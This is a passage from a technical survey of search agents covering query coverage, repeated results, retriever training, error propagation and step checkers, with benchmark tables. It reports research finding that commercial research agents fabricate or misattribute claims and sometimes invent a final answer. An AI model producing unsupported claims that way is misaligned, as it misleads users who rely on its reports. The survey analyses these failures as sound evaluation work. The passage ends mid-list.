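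It usually makes sense for the agent to ask a clarifying question after a first search, before it relies on any candidate. It can then ask "the Pebble Pony or the other toy?", which is easier to answer than "which toy do you mean?"

### Splitting the question

Even when a request is clear, an agent may search for only some of its parts. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BRIGHT-PRO, a benchmark that measures this. It has 739 questions from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, in seven subjects including biology, economics and robotics. Experts divided each question into aspects, 3.7 on average, rated the importance of each aspect from 1 to 5, and collected documents that support it. For example, explaining why the Earth's inner core is solid requires evidence that pressure raises melting points and evidence of how high the pressure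 is there.

GPT-5 scores an agent's answer on each aspect *a*, giving a mark *s*ₐ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The weighted coverage is Σ *w*ₐ*s*ₐ, where the weights *w*ₐ come from the experts' ratings and add up to 1.

In one run, a user asked what the value 317 meant under the heading EMXT in a climate table, and whether there was a better way to get monthly US climate data for 1992–2012. The agent made seven searches, all about the meaning and units of EMXT. It correctly explained that EMXT means extreme maximum temperature. For the second part, it improvised a download method from the one data product it had read about, and missed the datasets the experts had marked as suitable. Zhao and colleagues call this pattern "aspect tunnel vision". The run's weighted coverage was 0.50.

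Every query in that run was different, so a check for repeated queries would have missed the problem. It is visible in the trajectory because one part of the request never appears in any query.

An agent can also search for the parts of a question in the wrong order. In the toy question, it can't usefully search for the laboratory until it knows the toy's name. An early query containing "the toy" instead of its name is a sign of this mistake. But the agent can look up the meaning of EMXT and the source of the data in either order, or both at once.

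### Choosing a source and wording the query

There is little evidence on how well agents choose between sources, partly because many benchmarks give them only one search tool. *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (2026) gave an agent several ways to search video collections, and the other tools found some targets that its first text search had missed. In NoteVQA, by contrast, the agent kept searching the web for knowledge that was probably in forums its tools barely covered. In a trajectory, a poor choice of source looks like a long series of reworded queries to the same tool that return nothing relevant.

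How to word a query depends on the retriever. Zhao and colleagues first gave each retriever the original question, then connected the retriever to two agents that wrote their own queries and decided when to stop searching. The agents worked on a sample of 175 questions and received five passages per search. The retrieval score below runs from 0 to 100 and halves the credit for each further document on an aspect already covered. GPT-5 graded the answers from 1 to 5.

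| Retriever | Score on original question | GPT-5-mini: searches | GPT-5-mini: answer quality | Qwen3.5-122B: searches | Qwen3.5-122B: answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | 68.0 | 5.10 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 3.99 |
| DIVER-4B-1020 | 63.7 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 6.57 | 3.96 |
| RTriever-4B | 55.3 | 6.01 | 4.43 | 4.89 | 4.06 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 49.5 | 6.27 | 4.49 | 6.16 | 3.93 |
| GTE-7B | 45.5 | 6.67 | 4.51 | 5.83 | 3.95 |
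| ReasonIR-8B | 41.0 | 7.17 | 4.42 | 6.99 | 3.93 |
| BM25 | 40.3 | 5.73 | 4.42 | 5.21 | 4.01 |

Answer quality hardly varies with the retriever. The number of searches varies more, because the agents made up for most of the weaker retrievers by searching more. Zhao and colleagues rank retrievers with a score that takes about 5% off the answer quality for each extra search. On this score, BGE-Reasoner comes first with both agents. Averaged over the two agents, RTriever, which Zhao and colleagues trained themselves, comes second and BM25 third.

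BM25 was next to last of thirteen retrievers on the original questions. It did much better with agents because their follow-up queries contained the exact technical terms that it matches. But how well it does depends on the agent. When each agent had exactly three searches, BM25's retrieval score ranked sixth of ten with GPT-5-mini but eighth with Qwen3.5. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 found much less evidence with BM25 than with an embedding retriever. A builder should compare retrievers using the agent that will write the queries.

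Agents also put their own guesses into queries, as the LiveBrowseComp experiments showed. A builder can spot these guesses by looking for names in a query that appear neither in the request nor in any earlier result.

### Rewriting after poor results

When a search fails, agents often try much the same thing again. According to *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), they tend to alternate between rewriting a query heavily and resubmitting an earlier one. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analysed more than 14 million real search requests from agents and found that near-repeats of a query shared about 78% of their results with the previous search, compared with about 7% for queries that explored a new direction.

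Rewording a query doesn't always bring new documents. In another BRIGHT-PRO run, the user asked whether animals or plants from different biological families can produce offspring together. The agent searched twelve times with very different queries, from "somatic hybridization protoplast fusion" to the names of two baboon species. The searches returned 60 results but only 28 distinct documents. A passage about the closest relatives of primates came up seven times, and one about human monogamy came up five times. The agent found three of the seven gold documents but missed the main passages on what prevents fertilisation between distant species and on why embryos from such crosses fail.

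That is a single run, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, found the same tendency in 26,482 trajectories from Tongyi DeepResearch. All ten results of the first search were new to the agent, but on average only 7.6 were new in the second search, 6.6 in the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onwards. More than half of the documents the agent had opened came up again in a later search, and 44% of those reappearances were in first place. An ordinary retriever can't avoid this, because it receives only the latest query and has no record of what the agent has read.

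In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six open models on BrowseComp-Plus with the same retriever and found that the best agents issued far fewer redundant queries. GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches per question, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest, 38.0%, with a median of 33. Repetition may be a symptom of difficulty as much as a cause of failure, since an agent that finds the evidence early has no reason to repeat a query.

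Chen, Wang and colleagues used a simple way to bring in new documents when they collected training data. Their search tool retrieved 100 candidates, removed any it had already returned, and showed the ten best of the rest. If a removed document would have made the top ten, the tool listed its title separately so that the agent could still open it. Keeping those titles is important because in about 27% of the useful visits in the training data, the agent opened a document that an earlier search had returned.

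### How training shapes queries

Many search agents, like Search-R1, learn to write queries through training that rewards only the final answer. Roughly, this training makes the choices in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely.

The reward does not distinguish good queries from bad ones within a run. If an agent makes four useless searches and then a good one, a right answer reinforces all five. If it finds the right page but misreads it, training discourages a good query. If the model already knew the answer, its queries get credit even if they contributed nothing. Over many runs these errors partly cancel out, but the reward still doesn't directly favour covering every aspect of the question or avoiding repeated searches.

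A builder can also train the retriever to suit the agent's queries. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-R*, published in January, did this with queries from a 7-billion-parameter agent. Their method takes each query in a trajectory and does the following:

1. It retrieves 20 candidate passages.
2. A larger model scores each passage from 0 to 100 for how well it answers that query.
3. The agent continues the run from that point with only one of the passages, and a program checks the final answer. The method repeats this for every passage.
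4. Passages that led to a right answer rank first, with ties broken by the relevance score. The top passage becomes the positive example if it led to a right answer and scored at least 60. Lower-ranked passages become negative examples.

The retriever then learns to place the query, together with the original question, closer to the positive passage than to the negative ones. Next, Liu and colleagues retrained the agent with the new retriever, collected its new queries and trained the retriever again. A third cycle brought no improvement.

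They tested the result with three agents on seven question sets. The scores are average percentages of exactly matching answers.

| Agent | Best other retriever | Agentic-R |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' own agent | 41.8 | 45.0 |
| R1-Searcher | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| SimpleDeepSearcher | 37.7 | 39.4 |

The first comparison gives Agentic-R an advantage, because that agent had trained with an earlier version of it. The gain of about two points with the other agents better indicates what a builder could expect. Liu and colleagues' own agent needed about 10% fewer searches with Agentic-R than with REPLUG, a retriever trained for ordinary RAG, on one question set and 15% fewer on another. These results all come from small agents searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and Liu and colleagues' own agent could make at most five searches per question. They took their training questions from the same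 sources as two of the seven test sets.

Longer runs may need a different design. Liu and colleagues found that giving the retriever the agent's previous queries made retrieval worse, while Chen, Wang and colleagues found that it helped. Their retriever, ITER, also learns to rank documents lower once the agent has read them and found them useful, which may explain the difference. On BrowseComp-Plus, Tongyi DeepResearch reached 49.2% accuracy with ITER, compared with 45.3% with a version that saw only the current query.

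### Three checks on a running search

A builder doesn't need to know the right answer to detect repeated results and neglected parts of the question. In this invented example, a user asks which laboratory tested the toy that Company A recalled in March, and how many injuries the toy caused. Each search returns five documents, numbered here in order of first appearance.

| Search | Documents returned | New documents | Overlap with previous list | Part of the request |
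|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A toy recall March | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | – | Toy |
| Pebble Pony safety certificate | 2, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 | 11% | Laboratory |
| Pebble Pony PP-2 test laboratory | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 67% | Laboratory |
| Who tested the Pebble Pony | 2, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 67% | Laboratory |

A search's new documents are the results that no earlier search in the run returned. Their number normally falls somewhat during a run, as the Tongyi DeepResearch figures show, so an alert should compare it with the usual number at that point. Two searches in a row with almost nothing new are a good reason to change the source, filter out results already returned or ask the user.

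The overlap between successive lists *A* and *B* is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, the number of documents in both lists divided by the number in either. If successive queries and their results are both nearly the same, the agent is repeating itself and needs to try another approach. If the queries differ but the results don't, as in the hybrid search, the fault is more likely in the retriever or the collection. Overlap alone won't reveal an agent that alternates between two queries, but the count of new documents will.

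For the third check, a model lists the parts of the request before the first search, and the program then records which part each query addresses. In the invented run, no query has addressed injuries after four rounds, even though the agent has known the toy's name since the first round. In the climate run, the program would have recorded seven searches for one part and none for the other.

This last check can't catch a part that is missing from the list. The experts behind BRIGHT-PRO revised their aspects as they found documents, so the agent should be able to add parts during the search. A separate model call that sees only the request is less likely to leave out the same part as the agent. Since a query about injuries may return nothing useful, the program should mark a part as covered only when a retrieved passage addresses it.

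## How an early error spreads through later steps

An agent can write varied queries and cover every part of a request but still give a wrong answer because it made an early mistake and based the rest of its search on it.

Suppose that in the earlier toy-recall question, Company A had also recalled another toy, the Copper Kite, in February and updated that notice in March. The first search returns both notices, and the agent opens the wrong one.

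| Step | Action | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search("Company A toy recall March") | Both recall notices |
| 2 | fetch(Copper Kite notice, updated in March) | The toy is the Copper Kite, model CK-1 |
| 3 | search("Copper Kite CK-1 safety test certificate") | Three shop listings and one test certificate |
| 4 | fetch(test certificate) | Laboratory C tested model CK-1 |
| 5 | stop | Answer: Laboratory C, with the notice and the certificate as evidence |

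The right answer is still Laboratory B, but every query is well formed and both documents are real. Company A did recall the Copper Kite, and Laboratory C did test it, so someone who checks the citations one at a time may find nothing wrong. The mistake was matching the first document to the question, and the only sign of it is the original date on the notice. As with the Pathea question, later searches are unlikely to reveal the mistake, because no query from step 3 onwards mentions Company A or March.

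### Compounding and recovery

The simplest model of an agent's run assumes that each of its *n* steps is correct with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, and that the run succeeds only if every step is correct. The chance of success is then *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 20, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to *s*. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, the answer is ln *s* / ln *p*. For a 50% chance of success, that gives about 14 steps at *p* = 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows a much longer run. The paper states that the formula assumes constant accuracy and no self-correction.

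It is easy to add self-correction. The version below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Call an agent "on track" if its findings so far would lead to the right answer. At each step, an agent that is on track leaves the track with probability *e*, and one that is off track returns with probability *r*. If *a*ₜ is the probability of being on track after *t* steps, and the agent starts on track, then

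*a*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *e*)*a*ₜ + *r*(1 − *a*ₜ),

which gives

*a*ₙ = *r*/(*r* + *e*) + *e*/(*r* + *e*) × (1 − *e* − *r*)ⁿ.

With *e* = 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Chance of recovery per step | On track after 20 steps | On track after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 45% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 80% |

The formula reduces to *p*ⁿ if the agent never recovers. Otherwise, the probability of being on track levels off at *r*/(*r* + *e*), which depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so doubling the recovery rate helps as much as halving the error rate in a long run. Preventing errors helps more when the run is shorter and recovery is rare. For example, when *r* = 0.02, halving *e* raises the probability of being on track after 20 steps from 45% to 67%, while doubling *r* raises it only to 53%. But an agent that never recovered would need an error rate of 1.1% per step,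 instead of 5%, to have an 80% chance of being on track after 20 steps.

A single value of *r* is a simplification, because some errors are much easier to notice than others. An agent that follows a dead link notices immediately and can try another page. But after step 2 of the Copper Kite run, the agent's chance of recovery is close to zero.

### Failed steps and failed searches

Yu and colleagues published error counts that can be used to test the simple model. They sort errors into two levels. System-level errors occur between the agent and its tools, such as a call the program can't parse, a search for the wrong kind of thing, or a page that blocks automated readers. Task-level errors are errors of judgement that can occur even when every tool works, such as stopping too early or ignoring evidence the agent has already retrieved.

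To count system-level errors, Yu and colleagues ran MiroThinker-30B, an open model trained for research tasks, on about 100 questions from each of four test sets. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, XBench-DS is a Chinese set of multi-step searches, and GAIA has general questions that need several steps and tools. They used a program to extract each tool call and the agent's stated reason for it, then used GPT-5 to check whether the two matched.

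| Test set | Steps per question | Steps without a system-level error | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 46.7 | 75.1% | 17.0% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 61.7 | 78.8% | 42.0% |
| XBench-DS | 43.8 | 62.8% | 73.0% |
| GAIA | 42.3 | 27.9% | 63.1% |

The table shows that a run can succeed despite many failed steps. If every step had to succeed, the agent would answer about one BrowseComp question in 600,000 and practically no GAIA questions, but it did far better on both. It did best on the two sets where it made the most system-level errors, though this doesn't suggest that errors help, because the four sets differ in difficulty. (Yu and colleagues write that these errors were most concentrated on XBench-DS, but their own counts are much higher for GAIA.)

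The kinds of error on GAIA help explain this. In 2,390 of the 3,145 faulty steps, the agent used a tool for the wrong purpose or used a general tool when a specialised one was available. For example, one agent misused a search engine by pasting in the address of a page it was trying to open. This wastes a step but adds nothing false to the history, and the agent can detect that it didn't get the page.

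The exponent in *p*ⁿ should therefore count only the steps that the answer depends on. In a run of 40 steps, the answer may depend on only three or four choices, such as which toy the user means. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of four choices right, it has an 81% chance of getting them all right. These system-level counts don't measure how often such choices go wrong, because picking the wrong toy is not a system-level error.

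For task-level errors, Yu and colleagues compared MiroThinker-30B with GPT-5-mini. Added up over the four test sets, GPT-5 gave the following labels.

| Label | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 198 | 113 |
| Stopped too early | 18 | 174 |
| Ineffective queries | 79 | 67 |
| Ignored evidence it had retrieved | 50 | 6 |
| Relied on snippets without opening pages | 34 | 38 |
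| Kept following irrelevant pages | 26 | 5 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini tends to stop searching early, while MiroThinker keeps going but writes poor queries and overlooks evidence. The difference in stopping is very clear, but the difference in queries is weak because GPT-5-mini received almost as many labels for ineffective queries as MiroThinker. GPT-5-mini may also have had fewer chances to overlook evidence, since its runs often ended before it had gathered much.

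An early error causes different problems in these two models. An agent that stops soon after choosing the Copper Kite has little chance of finding the other notice. An agent that continues has more chances to find it, but these help only if it pays attention to what it finds, which MiroThinker often did not do.

These labels have limits because GPT-5 assigned them after seeing the correct answer. The prompt told it to label a run a success if the agent had retrieved everything needed to match that answer. Yu and colleagues found that the runs labeled error-free closely matched the runs with correct answers, and they take this as support for their categories, but much of the agreement follows from the prompt. A judge model given the correct answer will also tend to find some error in a failed run. The printed prompt omits two categories that the results count, ignored evidence and reliance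 on snippets.

The agreement also does not always hold. On XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini answered 41% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5, acting as the judge, rated only 19% of its runs free of error. At least 22 correct answers therefore came from runs that GPT-5 had marked as flawed, mostly for stopping too early. GPT-5-mini may have learned those answers in training, or GPT-5 may have required more evidence than was necessary.

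Yu and colleagues also examined 100 reports from each of two deep research agents. They looked for three faults: ignoring contradictions between sources or relying too much on one source, filling gaps with unsupported claims, and drifting away from the request. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, drifted from the request in 51 reports. Step Deep Research, running on the smaller Step-3.5-Flash, made unsupported claims in 80.

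They suggest that errors cascade in Step Deep Research, where 18 of 100 reports both ignored contradictions and contained unsupported claims. But 23 reports ignored contradictions and 80 contained unsupported claims, so about 18 would do both even if the faults were unrelated (0.23 × 0.80 = 18.4%). The evidence for linked errors is stronger in Open Deep Research, where all ten reports that ignored contradictions also drifted from the request, but a difficult request could cause both faults without one leading to the other.

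### Tracing errors through a research run

To observe propagation directly, a researcher has to trace a later step back to the false claim behind it. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, attempted this with a benchmark called DeepHalluBench. They use "hallucination" broadly, to cover four types of error:

- A grounding error is a claim that its sources do not support. The claim is fabricated if nothing the agent retrieved supports it, and misattributed if another retrieved document supports it but the cited one does not.
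- A noise-induced error occurs when the agent retrieves relevant evidence but uses less relevant evidence instead.
- An intent error is an action that departs from the user's request, or a part of the request that no action addresses.
- A propagation error is a planned action that builds on an earlier false claim.

Commercial agents rarely provide a full log, so Zhan and colleagues reconstructed each trajectory from what the agent's web page displayed. A language model then split the request into parts, the plans into single actions, and the summaries and final report into single claims.

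For each claim, a program selected up to five passages that might support it. It took them from the cited pages if the claim was in the report, and from everything retrieved if the claim came from earlier in the run. A small model accepted the claims that a passage clearly supported, and a larger one, DeepSeek-v3.2, decided the rest. If a cited page did not support a claim, the program searched the other retrieved documents to tell misattribution from fabrication. It compared unsupported claims from earlier in the run with claims it had already accepted, so that it would not count a reasonable inference as a fabrication.

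To measure noise, the program grouped passages with similar content and ranked the groups by relevance to the request. It gave each group that the agent ignored a penalty of *S* × *N* / *R*, where *S* is the number of passages in the group, *R* is its rank, and *N* is the number of lower-ranked groups that the agent used. For example, if the agent ignores the second-ranked group, which has three passages, but uses five lower-ranked groups, the penalty is 3 × 5 / 2 = 7.5. The noise score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the largest possible total.

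Finally, a model compared each action with the request, the earlier actions and the relevant findings. It marked actions that departed from the request or built on a false claim. The propagation rate is the share of all actions that built on false claims.

Zhan and colleagues tested five commercial agents and one open one, from Salesforce. All figures below are percentages, and lower is better.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score | Actions off the request | Parts of request neglected | Actions built on false claims |
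|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 27.6 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 31.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 39.1 | 3.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 23.5 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 48.1 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

Grok has no figures for the last three columns because its web page does not show its plans. No agent is best on every measure. Salesforce has the lowest noise score, perhaps because it retrieves less, but it misattributes more claims and neglects more parts of the request than any other agent.

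Depending on the agent, 22% to 32% of claims failed the grounding check, but the benchmark is a stress test, and a typical user would probably see lower rates. Zhan and colleagues started with 322 questions from three existing test sets and ran two other agents on all of them. They kept the 25 questions from each set on which those two agents had the highest average error scores, then added 25 questions that have no answer.

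The grounding check also makes mistakes. It classified 95.2% of claims correctly on FEVER and 87.3% on a set of scientific claims, so a difference of a few points between two agents may not be meaningful. Two people checked 20 trajectories by hand. They found problems in 71% of the units they reviewed in the first round and 4% in the third, after two rounds of changes to the prompts. They used the same trajectories each time, so the rate would probably be higher on new ones.

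### How often errors propagate, and where they start

For the five agents with visible plans, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier false claim. The hand-checked runs averaged about 155 actions and 286 claims. At these rates, a run of that size would have between zero and three such actions and 28 or more fabricated claims, so most false claims seem to lead to no further search.

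That is only partly reassuring, because one wrong action can ruin an answer. The Copper Kite run might not count as propagation. A grounding check would accept the claim that Company A recalled the Copper Kite, because the claim is true and the notice supports it. Later actions would then build on a true claim about the wrong toy. The rate also covers only actions, so it leaves out false claims that lead directly to other false claims.

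Zhan and colleagues graphed the errors in each run, drawing an arrow from each error to any later error that depended on it. They could do this for only three agents, because the others did not show enough of their intermediate work. In the Gemini and OpenAI runs, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones came in the first third of the run.

They call this a "domino effect", but early errors would lead to more later errors even if they were no more harmful than others, because more steps follow them. If errors occurred evenly through a run and any two were equally likely to be linked, the earlier error of a linked pair would fall in the first third 56% of the time (1 − (2/3)²). So 57% is close to what chance would produce. The program also draws an arrow when one false claim implies another, so an arrow could mean only that the final report repeats a false claim from an earlier summary.

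Catching errors early has practical value regardless of this graph. A correction at step 2 of the Copper Kite run would save three steps, while one at step 5 would mean starting the search again. Later steps are worth checking too, since Salesforce's agent made more than 40% of its errors in the last third of the run.

### Early and repeated evidence

An agent can recover from an early error only if it uses the evidence it finds later. Zhan and colleagues found that the agents used far fewer passages from the later stages of a run than from the start. Noise scores also tended to rise in later stages, even when the agents retrieved more relevant documents. They call this the "Anchor Effect" and suggest that agents ignore new information once early findings have filled their context.

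Part of the drop may have a simpler cause. A passage retrieved early can support claims throughout the rest of the run, whereas a passage from the last search can support only the final claims. Later results may also repeat what the agent already knows. The rise in noise scores is harder to explain this way, because those scores penalise an agent for using less relevant evidence when it has better evidence.

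In NoteVQA, most of the agent's wrong answers also came from settling on an early guess and then looking for support for it. In the Copper Kite run, a later search might return the Pebble Pony notice, but that would help only if the agent compared the notice with its first choice.

Zhan and colleagues also report that agents prefer evidence that appears repeatedly. Among the most relevant quarter of the passage groups in each run, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. All six agents ignored small groups more often than large ones.

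This result is less convincing than it looks, because a group counted as used if the agent used any passage in it. If an agent ignores a single passage 83.6% of the time and treats each passage independently, it would ignore both passages in a group of two only 70% of the time. Larger groups would therefore seem to be used more often even if the agent had no preference for repetition. Zhan and colleagues controlled for relevance but not for this effect, so their comparison doesn't establish that agents prefer repeated evidence. Such a preference would still be a problem on the web, where many sites copy the same mistaken report.

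A stronger model did not remove these patterns in a small test. Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and ran it on 20 questions. The share of propagation in the late stage was 43.4% with GPT-4o and 42.7% with GPT-5, and the share of evidence use in the early stage was 38.9% and 39.4%, respectively. They conclude that the agent's workflow is responsible. A test of one agent on so few questions can't establish a general rule, but it is a reason to test the workflow.

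### Questions with no answer

If a question contains a false detail, every candidate the agent can choose is wrong. Suppose a user asks about a toy that Company A recalled in May, but the company issued no recall that month. An agent that doesn't notice may use the company's March recall notice instead, and the rest of the run will proceed normally.

Zhan and colleagues made 25 such questions by changing one detail in a solvable question, such as a date, a number or an attribute of a person. They spent about 30 minutes checking by hand that each new question had no answer. The correct response was to say that the question had no answer. They mixed these with 25 answerable questions from BrowseComp, ran each question twice, and counted a question as correct if either run was right.

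The last column below follows from their totals. It is the share of answerable questions for which the agent reported no answer.

| Agent | Answerable: correct | No answer: correctly rejected | Answerable: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 16% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 52% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 80% |

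Salesforce has the highest overall score, 40%, but it rejected answerable and impossible questions equally often and answered none correctly. An agent that replied "no answer" to everything would have scored 50%. Gemini rejected about seven answerable questions and none of the impossible ones.

None of the six agents was clearly able to tell when a question had no answer. Zhan and colleagues write that only OpenAI and Perplexity distinguish between answerable and impossible questions, but the last column shows that Perplexity rejected answerable questions more often than impossible ones. OpenAI rejected seven impossible questions and about four answerable ones, a difference too small to mean much. Qwen had the largest gap, rejecting 18 impossible questions and about 12 answerable ones. These counts are approximate because the total number of rejections may not treat the two runs in the same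 way as the scores.

Failing to find an answer does not establish that none exists. The answerable questions were unusually hard, and an agent that searched properly and found nothing would be right to say so, although this would be scored as a failure. In runs where Zhan and colleagues detected no error, Salesforce's agent tended to decline to answer, while the commercial agents often made up an answer at the end.

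### Errors that stay in the context

An early error can cause later errors when a later step uses its content, but it can also make a language model less accurate on steps that don't depend on it. The simple model leaves out the second effect because it assumes that *p* stays the same however many mistakes the history contains.

Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that needs no search or planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the smaller ones, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had updated its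 previous total correctly, so one wrong total did not automatically make later turns wrong.

The fall in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models handled long contexts better, but their size did not protect them from the effect of earlier errors.

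Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because a language model learns to continue its context in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. They also read annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA looked similar. The estimate is loose because it counts any failure in which earlier mistakes seemed to lead to a bad plan or a misjudgement of progress.

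Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before each answer, did not seem to be affected. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their history was all correct or all wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. A search agent has to use its earlier answers, because it needs the toy's name from one step to write the next query.

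Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, later tested reasoning models on material that was harder to ignore. They gave 11 models a problem with a wrong attempt at solving it, and told them to check the attempt before writing their own solution. The problems came from eight sets covering mathematics, science, code and puzzles, and the researchers kept only problems that the better open models solved some of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, HMMT, and 132 science questions from GPQA.

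| Model | HMMT, no attempt shown | HMMT, wrong attempt shown | GPQA, no attempt shown | GPQA, wrong attempt shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 66.8 | 49.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 35.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 47.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 57.6 | 34.2 |

The open models lost a great deal of accuracy, while the commercial models lost little or none. Because of the cost, Cheng and colleagues tested the commercial models only on mathematics contests. The HMMT problems were easy for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved nearly all of them when it saw no attempt. The results suggest that the strongest models resist the effect much better, but they don't establish that these models are immune on harder tasks.

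Accuracy still fell on most of the test sets when the prompt stated that the attempt was incorrect and warned against copying it. On a number puzzle, where a program could compare the structure of two solutions, the models' solutions were closer in structure to the wrong attempt when they had seen it than when they had not. When gpt-oss-20B concluded that the attempt was wrong, its accuracy often remained low, but the Nemotron models largely recovered in such cases.

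Removing the incorrect material worked better than labelling it. When a model first outlined a strategy without seeing the wrong attempt, then used that strategy to filter out the wrong steps, it regained much of the lost accuracy but needed at least twice as much computation. Cheng and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20B to start over when it found an error. On the 2024 problems from AIME, another mathematics contest, the training raised its score with a wrong attempt in context from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% when it saw no attempt. However, the trained model made less use of correct attempts.

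A search agent's situation lies between these two experiments. It has to use its earlier findings, just as Cheng and colleagues' models had to read the attempt. But its history usually contains one wrong fact among many right ones, not a complete wrong solution. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that in tests of seven open models on GPQA, over 75% of wrong choices repeated an error already in the conversation.

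As a search goes on, an agent has more to check, and the longer history may also make it less likely to correct itself. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), extra context made models reason more briefly and check their own work less often. Inserting a line telling them to recheck everything improved their answers, but it helped less when the long context was still there.

Reasoning seems to improve recovery on some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared how often reasoning models and ordinary models recovered after a detected failure in their work. On a set of visual puzzles, the reasoning models recovered 23.0% of the time, and on tasks that reward step-by-step computation they generally recovered two to three times as often as ordinary models. But on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the ordinary models recovered more often. A puzzle contains everything the model needs to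 find its mistake, so these rates are not values of *r* for a search agent. An agent that has chosen the Copper Kite has to return to the recall notice, or search for Company A's recalls again, to find the right toy.

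## Checking steps during a search and deciding when to stop

An agent often fails to notice an early mistake, so a developer can have a second model check each step before the agent relies on it. This checker reads the request, the history and the new step, then accepts or rejects the step. After a rejection, the program removes the step from the history and the agent tries again.

### What a checker can gain

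Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 5% of the steps an agent proposes are bad, and that a checker catches 80% of the bad steps but also rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 proposed steps, the checker would reject 400 bad steps and 475 good ones, and accept 100 bad steps and 9,025 good ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good steps | 9,025 | 475 |
| Bad steps | 100 | 400 |

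Of the 9,125 accepted steps, 1.1% are bad. A run of 20 accepted steps therefore contains no bad ones about 80% of the time (0.989²⁰), compared with 36% without a checker. The agent has to propose about 22 steps to get 20 accepted, and the checker has to read all 22.

The calculation assumes that each retry is a fresh attempt. If the agent instead makes the same mistake every time it reaches a difficult point, and the checker misses that mistake 20% of the time at random, unlimited retries will eventually let it through, and the chance of a clean run falls back to 36%. With a limit of three attempts, the mistake gets through 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). In the remaining cases the checker rejects all three attempts, and the program can tell the user that something is wrong.

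The calculation also assumes the checker can recognise every kind of mistake. Suppose half of the bad steps come from a misunderstanding the checker shares with the agent, so it catches none of these but 80% of the other bad steps. Then 3.2% of accepted steps are bad, and only 52% of 20-step runs contain no bad steps. A builder who tested the checker only on bad steps that don't come from the shared misunderstanding would still measure a catch rate of 80%.

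In the Copper Kite run, a checker that checked only whether the notice supports the step would miss the same error as the agent. It would also have to check whether the company recalled this toy in March, using the date of the recall rather than the date of the update.

### Training an agent with step scores

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, published in September, trained a checker for search agents and then used it to train an agent. They obtained the step scores as follows:

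1. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted 2,000 questions 16 times each, which gave 31,728 complete trajectories with 109,664 steps.
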